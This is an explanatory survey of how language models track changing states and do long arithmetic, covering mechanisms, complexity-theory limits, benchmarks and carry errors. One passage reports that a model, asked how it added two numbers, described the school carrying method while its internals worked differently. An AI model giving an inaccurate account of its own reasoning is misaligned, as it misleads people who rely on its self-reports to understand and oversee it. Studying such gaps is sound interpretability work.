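Failing to find a record with these probes doesn't prove that there isn't one. The probes were linear, meaning they could only add up the network's activity with fixed weights, so they might miss a record in a more complicated form. Tang and colleagues' next finding, about how the model removes objects, strengthens the case for parallel gathering.

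### The removal tag

Gathering facts at the end works easily when an object is put into a box, since the model only has to find the objects mentioned with that box. Tang and colleagues found that the model retrieves added objects in much the same way as it retrieves the box's initial contents. Removing an object is harder to track, because the text still mentions an apple after someone has taken it out of the box.

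CodeLlama-13B handles this with what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, a signal in the network's activity that makes the removed object a less likely answer later. They could read the tag at both the object's name and the box's number, so they erased it at each place to find out which one the model uses. Erasing it at the word "apple" made the model name the apple again, but erasing it at the box's number had no effect. The tag the model uses therefore marks the apple as removed in general, not from a particular box. When they added a sentence that removed the apple from some other box, the apple also became less likely relative to the other objects.

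This shortcut causes no mistakes in the original boxes task, where an object is never in two boxes at once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause mistakes in three other kinds of story and wrote 300 of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Story and question | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
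| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
| "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

In the stories where CodeLlama-13B had made the mistake, erasing the tag restored the object in 66% of the hat stories and 73% of the pill stories. It worked in only 24% of the peach stories, probably because the model also has to account for which sentence came first.

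The pill stories are the best evidence for the tag because the instruction about the pill is clear. A person might also leave out the hat, assuming that whoever wrote the instruction had confused the box numbers. The peach stories count against a simple version of the theory, at least for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It almost never made that mistake, so it must have had some way to let the later sentence override the earlier one.

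CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task overall. With the prompt that Tang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, it gave the exact contents of a box only 5.1% of the time after one operation on it, and 23.1% after two. Many of the errors were on empty boxes, which the model rarely recognised as empty. The researchers left these boxes out of most experiments, and often analysed only the items where the first object the model named was right. Their account is therefore mostly about how a weak model gets part of an answer right. Llama-3.1-70B did far better with two worked examples in its prompt. It was right 91.3% of the time after one operation and 57.3% after seven.

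### Does a correct answer show that a model updates a state?

The basic boxes task can be solved without tracking the boxes step by step. Every put, remove and move names the objects it affects, so an object's final location depends only on the last sentence that mentions it. A solver could check the last mention of each object, in any order, without working out what the boxes contained halfway through the story. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models didn't track the boxes step by step.

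A small change blocks this method. Kim and Schuster also tried stories with instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5". This doesn't name any objects, so the solver has to work out what was in Box 2 at that moment. GPT-3.5 still did better than guessing on these stories, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

Swaps have the same effect, since "Person A swaps hands with Person B" doesn't mention the apple. Rezaee and colleagues also tested models on a task where the last relevant sentence is enough. Switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off, and whether a room is lit depends only on the last press that affects it. Without an instruction to reason in writing, Llama 3 70B was right 88% of the time after five presses, but 32% after five swaps. Guessing is easier with lights, because there are two possible answers instead of three, but that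 can't explain such a large gap.

Models from late 2026 show a similar difference on much longer sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, whose items have up to 64,000 changes. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each change set a variable to a fixed value, as in *x* = 4. When the new value depended on current ones, as in *x* = *x* + 5 or a swap of two variables, accuracy fell as the sequences got longer and was close to zero on the hardest items. Formal results on what these networks can compute give some reason to expect this.

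A correct answer after a long series of swaps is therefore better evidence of state tracking than a correct answer about the boxes. It still doesn't show that the model kept a running record, because the whole story stays in the model's input. As Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WMIP*, final answers can't show whether a model maintains the states or recomputes them. This may not matter to someone who only needs the answer, but it matters for predicting mistakes, because a model with a running record of the boxes would have no trouble with the second pill.

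### Do the results apply to reasoning models?

Tang and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, which had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can list the contents of every box after each operation, then answer the question from the latest list alone.

Letting models write out their steps can raise scores a lot. Hou and colleagues gave 18 models stories in which three people gain, lose and give away points. With three to seven updates, the models got 31.7% right when they had to reply with only a number, and 88.0% on the same items when they could write out the steps. Part of this gap comes from the 16-token limit on number-only replies. On longer items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because all its responses hit the limit. But for most of the models, a low score without written steps was a poor predictor of the score with them. GPT-5.2 needed the steps least.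 With its reasoning mode off, it got 56 of the 60 items right with only a number, and all 60 with written steps.

The removal tag might still cause mistakes in a reasoning model. Each written step comes from the same kind of network, and a model that summarises several operations at once could drop the second pill from its list and then copy the mistake into later lists. Tang and colleagues suggest a reason why written steps should help. In CodeLlama-13B, the removal signal at the box's number, the one that could tell the two pills apart, gets weaker as the story gets longer. Written steps would shorten the text over which that signal has to last. They didn't test this, but a simple first test would be to give their three kinds of story to a reasoning model.

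## Which of these tasks can a transformer solve without writing out steps?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps they can perform in one forward pass. Researchers have used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to work out which tasks run into that limit. A transformer can in principle do long addition within the limit, but tracking five objects as they are shuffled probably runs into it.

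### Layers and chains of steps

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates all the lists at the same time, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. If one step needs the result of another, it must happen in a later layer. A longer text adds more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers.

A transformer can follow more than one step per layer. In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024) studied chains in which each state depends on an earlier one, such as moving the contents of box A to box B and later moving the contents of box B back. The first layer can link each state to the one before it, covering two states. In the next layer, each state can pick up what that earlier state has already gathered, so the coverage doubles to four states, then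 to eight. They proved that *n* changes need at least log₂(*n* + 1) layers, assuming that a layer can't jump to a state not yet linked to the current one.

The test used small transformers and sequences of 128 numbers, in which the longest chain had 15 links. The formula gives a minimum of four layers for this length. Networks with one, two and three layers got 49.9%, 77.6% and 90.9% right, and it took four or five layers to reach 100%.

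By the same formula, 64,000 changes require at least 16 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. This minimum covers only gathering the information, and combining it may take more layers.

### Three swaps by hand

Suppose five cups, numbered 1 to 5, hold the objects A to E, and someone makes three swaps:

```
start                 A B C D E
swap cups 1 and 2     B A C D E
swap cups 2 and 3     B C A D E
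swap cups 3 and 5     B C E D A
```

The same swaps in reverse order give E A B D C, so a solver can't just count how often each swap occurs.

A simpler task, parity, is to decide whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, but the order of the digits doesn't matter. A network can therefore count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd, instead of updating the answer at every 1 as someone reading from left to right would. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes a proof that eight layers of an idealised transformer are enough to do this for a row of any length.

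A solver can also merge swaps before applying them. For example, it could combine the second and third swaps into a single rearrangement that sends the object in cup 2 to cup 5, the one in cup 5 to cup 3 and the one in cup 3 to cup 2. Applying that to B A C D E gives the same result as before, B C E D A. Merging neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, takes about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* swaps. That is far fewer than *n*, but it still grows with the length of the list. Nobody knows how to keep the number of rounds fixed without an enormous network.

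Mathematicians call the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects S5, and the S5 word problem is to find the overall effect of a sequence of them. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem is this hard. Shuffles of up to four objects are "soluble", meaning they break down into a few stages of counting, each much like parity. The task in which three people swap an apple and a banana is therefore one of the easier cases in theory, even though several models did badly on it.

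### TC0 and the assumption behind the limit

To prove limits on transformers, researchers compare them with circuits made of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates between an input and the output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

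*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, the central one being that a transformer without written reasoning can only solve problems in TC0. To prove this, theorists replace each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed, and it needs majority gates because attention takes averages. The theorem allows the network's numbers to gain digits slowly as the input gets longer. If the number of digits is fixed, the network can only solve problems in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates, and can't compute parity for inputs of every length.

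The S5 word problem belongs to the class NC1, whose circuits use gates with at most two inputs and get deeper in proportion to log *n*. It is among the hardest problems in that class, so if it were in TC0, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a transformer can't solve the S5 word problem in one forward pass, for sequences of every length, depends on the two classes being different. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it is even possible that TC0 contains every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

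The AI-generated proofs of late 2026 have not settled whether TC0 and NC1 are different. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought result about how hard it is to compute certain polynomials. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

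Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. But Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm makes no practical difference. It amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. If TC0 and NC1 proved to be equal, the transformer that solved S5 in one pass might be just as impractical.

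### Addition and Sudoku

Addition can be done without working out the carries one column at a time, even though a carry can run through many columns. Whether a column receives a carry depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add to 9. If those digits add to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and if they add to 8 or less, it doesn't. In 2748 + 6253, the tens digits and the hundreds digits both add to 9, so the carry into the thousands column depends only on the units. Since 8 + 3 makes 11, the thousands column receives a carry.

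An idealised transformer can find the most recent item of a given kind in a single layer. Multi-digit addition needs this lookup and a fixed number of further steps, so in principle the transformer could add numbers of any length, though trained models still make mistakes in long sums. The same kind of lookup is enough for the basic boxes task.

Sudoku, generalized to *n*×*n* grids of any size, is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. If none exists, as most theorists expect, no transformer can solve Sudokus of every size in one pass, because everything in TC0 is also in P.

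NP-completeness has little bearing on a 9×9 grid, because it concerns how the work grows with the size of the grid in the worst case, and here the size is fixed. Ordinary programs solve 9×9 Sudokus almost instantly. Fortnow makes the general point in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that solvers may work well on the problems people care about even if no fast general method exists. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) describes NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, since good tools now handle many practical cases.

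For a language model, the number of Sudoku deductions that depend on one another matters more. A model that must fill in the grid row by row, without writing out steps, may need the result of a long chain of deductions to write the first digit.

### What written reasoning adds

According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits how many serial steps it can perform if it answers at once, but it can perform up to *T* steps if it first writes *T* intermediate tokens.

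With the five cups, a model could write B A C D E, then B C A D E, then B C E D A. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so a fixed number of layers can easily compute it. The number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for different amounts of written reasoning. The proofs use slightly different idealised versions of attention.

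| Written tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Any state tracking with a fixed set of states, including S5, but nothing that needs more than about *n*² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

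The second row means that a few words of reasoning add little in theory. For 64,000 swaps, log₂ *n* is only about 16. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many sequential problems may need written steps in proportion to the length of the input. If P and NP differ, Sudoku would need even more as the grids grow, because no fixed power of *n* is enough to solve every *n*×*n* puzzle.

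In the proofs for the last two rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes down each move and each symbol. To find the symbol in the current cell, it adds up the past moves to get the position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then. This is the same kind of lookup as finding the last sentence that mentions an apple.

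A network can also gain serial steps without writing anything by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such a looped transformer can do at least as much in a given number of repetitions as written reasoning can in the same number of tokens, and strictly more when that number is proportional to log *n*. Merging swaps in pairs suggests why, since each repetition can merge all the pairs at once, while each written token adds only one result.

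### StateBench

StateBench (November 2026) divides state tracking into four levels by what an update can do to a variable. It trains small networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tests them on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Level | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set *x* to 4 and never change it | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect at every length |
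| Aperiodic | Set *x* to 4, later to 2 | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect at every length |
| Soluble | Add 5 to *x* | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect at every length |
| General finite | Swap *x* and *y* | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned the training lengths, but failed on much longer sequences |

Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network. It stores a fixed-size set of numbers and updates it after every token, so it can take as many serial steps as there are tokens. One of the two versions tested could also reverse the sign of part of what it had stored. On swaps, that version kept working up to about ten times the training length, while the other got worse as soon as the sequences were longer than in training. Hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and a transformer behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

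One version of the transformer used a standard method of marking each token's position, and on the easier levels it kept working on inputs up to about ten times the training length. The other had no position marking and got worse as soon as inputs exceeded the training length.

The comparison between levels is fairly well controlled. The developers first generate a sequence that mixes swaps with updates to new fixed values, then make the other three versions by replacing the swaps with additions or fixed values. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables (2, 4, 8 or 16) and updates in the same places. Strictly, only the swap items with 8 or 16 variables belong to the hardest level, because the permutations of four or fewer objects form a solvable group.

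Models with general training did worse than the theory allows. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid version of it scored about 90% on aperiodic items. On swaps they did no better than chance, which was 20% with five answer choices. These figures are for whichever of six formats the model scored highest on. Some small models were almost perfect on r-trivial items in one format but close to chance when the same items were written as spreadsheet instructions.

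The commercial models whose accuracy fell on the two harder levels were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all from September 2026. They had to produce the final state themselves, and their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Since they are reasoning models, the limit on a single forward pass can't by itself explain this drop. A model that wrote out the state after each of 64,000 updates would need hundreds of thousands of tokens. It might skip steps to save space, or make one mistake and carry it forward.

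The StateBench paper argues that its two harder levels, additions and swaps, matter for understanding source code. It measures sensitivity, the share of steps in a program at which changing a variable could change the final result. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for the two easier levels, 0.76 for additions and 0.75 for swaps. Short Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, included one cluster with very low sensitivity and another with very high sensitivity. Mathematically, sensitivity stays high as sequences grow only at the two harder levels, so the paper concludes that much real code requires the kind of tracking those levels test.

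The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The mathematical result describes what happens as sequences get longer, but a three-line function in which every line matters has high sensitivity without being hard to follow. Sensitivity also doesn't distinguish additions from swaps, so it can't show that ordinary code contains anything as hard as S5.

### Whether the limit explains a failure

A proof that some transformer can solve a task doesn't mean that training will produce that transformer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes this limit of its own results, which show that written steps make more problems solvable but not that a model will learn to use them. StateBench has two examples of trained models falling short of what is possible in theory. Even a transformer with fixed precision can in theory solve r-trivial problems of any length, but the transformers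 trained on these problems failed on long sequences. The hybrid version of Olmo 3 has a design that can in theory track any finite set of states, but it did no better than chance on swaps.

Proofs that a transformer can't solve a task apply to trained models more directly than proofs that it can, because training can't produce a network that doesn't exist. But they only rule out a single network that solves the task at every input length. A large enough network could still solve it at any one length, if only by storing all the answers.

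A model that fails after a few swaps has therefore probably not reached the limit. Llama 3 70B failed at five swaps without written reasoning, but it has 80 layers, and Fagnou and colleagues' minimum for five changes is three. The task is also soluble, so the TC0 limit does not rule it out. More likely, the model never learned a method that works. In StateBench, swap sequences with higher sensitivity were harder even for networks that could learn the task, which also suggests a difficulty in learning.

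Varying the number of layers would test this more directly. If limited depth is the obstacle, networks with more layers should handle longer sequences, as they did in Fagnou and colleagues' experiment with chains of 15 links.

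## Why do models make mistakes in long sums?

Although a transformer can in theory add numbers of any length, trained models still get long sums wrong, often because they misalign the digits or miss a carry. Long sums are hard partly because models usually write the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left.

### How far away a carry can start

In 2748 + 6253, the tens and the hundreds both add to 9 and pass on any carry they receive, so the units determine whether the answer begins with 8 or 9. A model that starts its answer straight away has to take the last pair of digits into account before it writes the first digit of the answer.

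Few sums require looking that far ahead. Ten of the 100 ordered pairs of digits add to 9 (0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on), and a column with one of these pairs produces a carry only if it receives one. Another 45 pairs add to 10 or more and always produce a carry, and the other 45 never do. The second column is therefore enough to determine the first digit in 90% of random sums, and the second and third together are enough in 99%. In a 20-digit sum, the units affect the first digit only if all 18 columns in between add to 9, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

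A random test set contains few of the hardest sums, so a model can get a perfect score without being able to solve them. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote new weights directly into two small Qwen models so that they could add. All ten resulting versions scored 100% on 3,000 random sums, 100 at each length from 1 to 30 digits. But the agent reported that all ten can fail when a sum has a run of between five and eight neighbouring columns that each add to 9. On average, only about 0.3 of 3,000 such random sums would contain a run of five, so this kind of test will usually miss the flaw.

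Researchers who want hard addition problems have to construct them. One way is to pick the first number at random, then get most digits of the second by subtracting the corresponding digit of the first from 9.

### Digits in the wrong columns

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Google researchers Bie, Dick and colleagues gave seven models 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, but it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result.

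Two kinds of mistake, misalignment and close carry errors, explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways, such as 2748 + 62530 instead of 2748 + 6253. In a close carry error, a digit is off by one because the column to its right adds to 9 or 10, counting any carry it receives. For example, a model might answer 8001 instead of 9001 for 2748 + 6253. Close carry errors were the most common kind for Claude Opus 4.1, and misalignment was the most common for the other two.

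The way numbers are split into tokens seems to affect how models misalign them. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 2748 becomes 274 and 8. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also use groups of three, and when they misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three places. For the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, the shift was usually one place.

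Models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so switching to these tokens is not a simple fix. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help, but that mixing tokens of different lengths reduces the benefit.

Grouping digits from the left also causes trouble when the answer has more digits than the numbers being added. In 7412 + 6253 = 13665, the first groups, 741 and 625, add to 1366, but the first group of the answer holds only 136, so the fourth digit has to move into the next group. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that in sums of this kind, the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Its accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of carries. This makes sense, because a column that adds to 15 produces a carry whatever happens to its right.

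### Approximate rules inside the model

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models miss carries because they look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add to 9, so a model that ignores the units can't determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

They tested the idea on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. Just before the models wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could read that digit from the models' internal activity with high accuracy. The probes did less well on the tens digit, and got the units digit right less than 24% of the time. Both models struggled with the first digit when the tens digits added to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. They did well otherwise. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, had the same problem in six-digit sums. It often got the thousands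 digit wrong when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model looking one column ahead, and guessing when that column adds to 9, would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Random digits add to 9 a tenth of the time, so the predicted accuracy should be about 95%. Three of the four scores were above 97%, which suggests the models did somewhat better than guessing when the next column added to 9.

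In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One pathway in the network estimated the answer at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Combining an estimate with a last digit works for two-digit numbers, but in a long sum it leaves the middle digits undetermined.

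Nikankin and colleagues also found several flawed mechanisms working in parallel in Llama models, each of which made the right answer more likely. Bie and colleagues summarise this work.

Models may also contain information about carries without using it in any simple way. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carries from the activity of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the model to see whether the digit that depends on it would change too. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases, and a second never did. The carry may be spread across the network in a form that these methods can't isolate, or the model may rely on something else.

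Dalton also built sums with different carry patterns. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct finished its answer, it was right about 100% of the time with two digits, 82% with four and 70% with six. Accuracy did not fall steadily as carry chains got longer, and some sums with long chains were easier than more varied sums with shorter ones. This doesn't contradict the idea of a one-column look-ahead, because half of the prompts asked the model to write out its steps, and a model that writes out its work from right to left can handle a long chain one carry at a time.

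### Training on short sums and testing on long ones

Researchers train small transformers on short sums and test them on longer ones to find out whether they have learned a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) did this with GPT-2 small, using numbers of up to six digits. When trained on sums in ordinary notation, the network got 30.18% right at the lengths used in training and none at greater lengths. A format that sets out the columns raised accuracy at the training lengths to 99.5%, but accuracy was 58.34% with one or two extra digits and 1.36% with three or four.

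Another change is to write the answer backwards. For 2748 + 6253, the network writes 1, 0, 0, 9. Each digit then depends only on one pair of digits and the carry from the pair before, so the network never has to look ahead.

It still has to find the right pair. Transformers usually get information about the order of tokens from a position encoding, and a network trained on short sums may not have learned to use the positions that occur only in longer ones. Index hints label each digit with a letter for its place. With the digits reversed as well, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes `a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9`, and the network can match each *a* with the other *a*. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists how far earlier experiments got with such changes:

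| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added successfully | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 9 digits | No position encoding, reversed digits |
| 10 digits | 11 digits | No position encoding |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | No position encoding, index hints |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | Two special position encodings, reversed digits, index hints |

One of the encodings in the last row represents the distance between tokens. The other uses position numbers drawn from a larger range during training than the test will need, so that long sums contain no position numbers the network hasn't seen.

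The best results were fragile. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), ten training runs on numbers of up to 40 digits reached almost the same, very low training error but performed very differently on longer sums. *Position Coupling* (2024) reports that index hints didn't work beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70. The paper's own method gives digits with the same place value the same position number. It also proves that a one-layer transformer can add extremely long numbers with this numbering.

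These labels help a lot even though they contain no information about how to carry, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in lining up the digits. But as *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* points out, a model can know how digits align and still lack a procedure that stays reliable as the numbers grow.

Language models with general training have the same problem. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen2.5-1.5B on sums of up to 12 digits. The model then got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits, and none at 21 to 30. With the weights that the coding agent wrote, the same model got 100% right at every length up to 30, although the agent could run it only on sums of up to 12 digits. A network of this size can therefore carry out a much better method than the one it learned from short sums.

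### Multiplication and *Faith and Fate*

*Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues, asked a similar question about multiplication in 2023. It also tested models on dynamic programming, in which a solver builds up an answer from the answers to smaller problems. Both tasks require many steps that depend on one another. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes *n*² single-digit products, which is 16 for four digits and 400 for twenty, and the solver then has to add them up. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were matching parts of a problem to familiar ones from their training rather than following a general procedure. On this account, a model fails on a large problem because the problem contains combinations of steps that weren't in the model's training data.

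Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the same two kinds of task. For dynamic programming, they put the full method in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still fell on longer problems, roughly following a curve they had derived by assuming that small errors in attention build up. They therefore attribute the mistakes to noise instead of an inability to combine steps. However, a good fit doesn't rule out pattern matching, which could also cause more mistakes on longer problems.

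Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, so that 7869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9. Each power of *x* labels a digit's place, much as an index hint does. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Such a large improvement from labelling the digits is hard to explain if models fail only because they haven't encountered the right combinations of steps.

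Transformer parts can also do long multiplication when their weights are written directly instead of trained. Rivadeneira Quintero's coding agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits, but the weights it wrote multiplied numbers of 13 to 20 digits with 100% accuracy. Extra weights trained on the same practice material reached 0.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agent-written parts did some of their arithmetic at higher numerical precision than language models normally use.

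The strongest models of late 2026 can do these multiplications when they write out their reasoning. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and all three got every one right. They can't have memorised the answers, because there are far too many pairs of 20-digit numbers. They may still rely on familiar smaller calculations, as a person does with the times tables, but they can now combine hundreds of them reliably.

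### How many digits can current models add?

A perfect score on addition means little unless we know how long the numbers were. In *Artificial Effort* (May 2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues reported that 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 100% on their addition task. Each model answered 20 problems, each with three numbers of at most three digits. The task comes from experimental economics, where researchers use it to measure human effort, so it was not designed to find the limits of a machine's arithmetic.

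Mohsenvand tested much longer sums on 31 October 2026. The models ran at high or maximum reasoning settings and could use up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The test description mentions no calculator or code tool. The table shows how many of 20 sums each model got right at three of the five lengths.

| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
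| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The first three models also solved every sum of 10 and 30 digits, so they made no mistakes up to 100 digits. But the samples are small, and a model that gets one sum in twenty wrong still has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 sums. The models did far better than those Bie and colleagues tested, but this may not be only because they are newer, since Bie and colleagues' prompt asked for just the answer.

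Gemini 4 Argon failed eleven times at 1,000 digits, eight of them because it ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens also caused most failures of the three open models in the table. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their wrong answers looked like their right ones, and differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A missed carry can change a single digit, but leaving out a digit or misaligning a column could make hundreds wrong.

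Mohsenvand also built a system that avoids such errors by making every step small. A conventional program gives a small trained model one column at a time and stores the digit it produces. For addition, the model receives two digits, either of which may be blank, and possibly a carry, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases. Mohsenvand checked all 242. If the model gets every case right and the program works correctly, sums of any length will be right. This guarantee doesn't extend to a model that can also read its earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, some model of that kind would pass them all and still fail on a longer problem.

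## How does accuracy fall as the required output gets longer?

A model that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. Exact-match accuracy therefore falls as the required output grows, even if no step is harder than the one before. Many measured accuracy curves stay near 100% for longer than this predicts and then drop faster, and researchers disagree about why.

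### The independent-error law

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of the task's length or what happened in earlier steps, and never recovers from a mistake. It then gets all *N* steps right with probability *p*ᴺ. Half of all attempts succeed when *p*ᴺ = 0.5, which gives *N* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is about 69 steps if *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps if *p* = 0.999.

When errors are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its per-step error rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes that length about ten times as long, but adds less than one percentage point to the score on a one-step test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of short tasks can hide progress.

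The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord applied the same law to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as programming on their own, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, and the 50% length works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

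A constant error rate per step can look like a sudden collapse if accuracy isn't plotted against the number of steps. If a model got each move right with probability *p* = 0.999, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 77% of the time with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves).

The chance of completing a task always equals the chance of passing the first step, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. The independent-error law also assumes that the chance of passing is the same at every step and in tasks of every length. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives an example of the multiplication from command-line tasks that the benchmark divides into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%, which gave success rates of 47% and 16% over six segments.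 The figures would multiply out like this even if later segments were harder, because 88% and 74% are geometric means of the rates for the separate segments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the independent-error law as a useful null model and not as a confirmed law.

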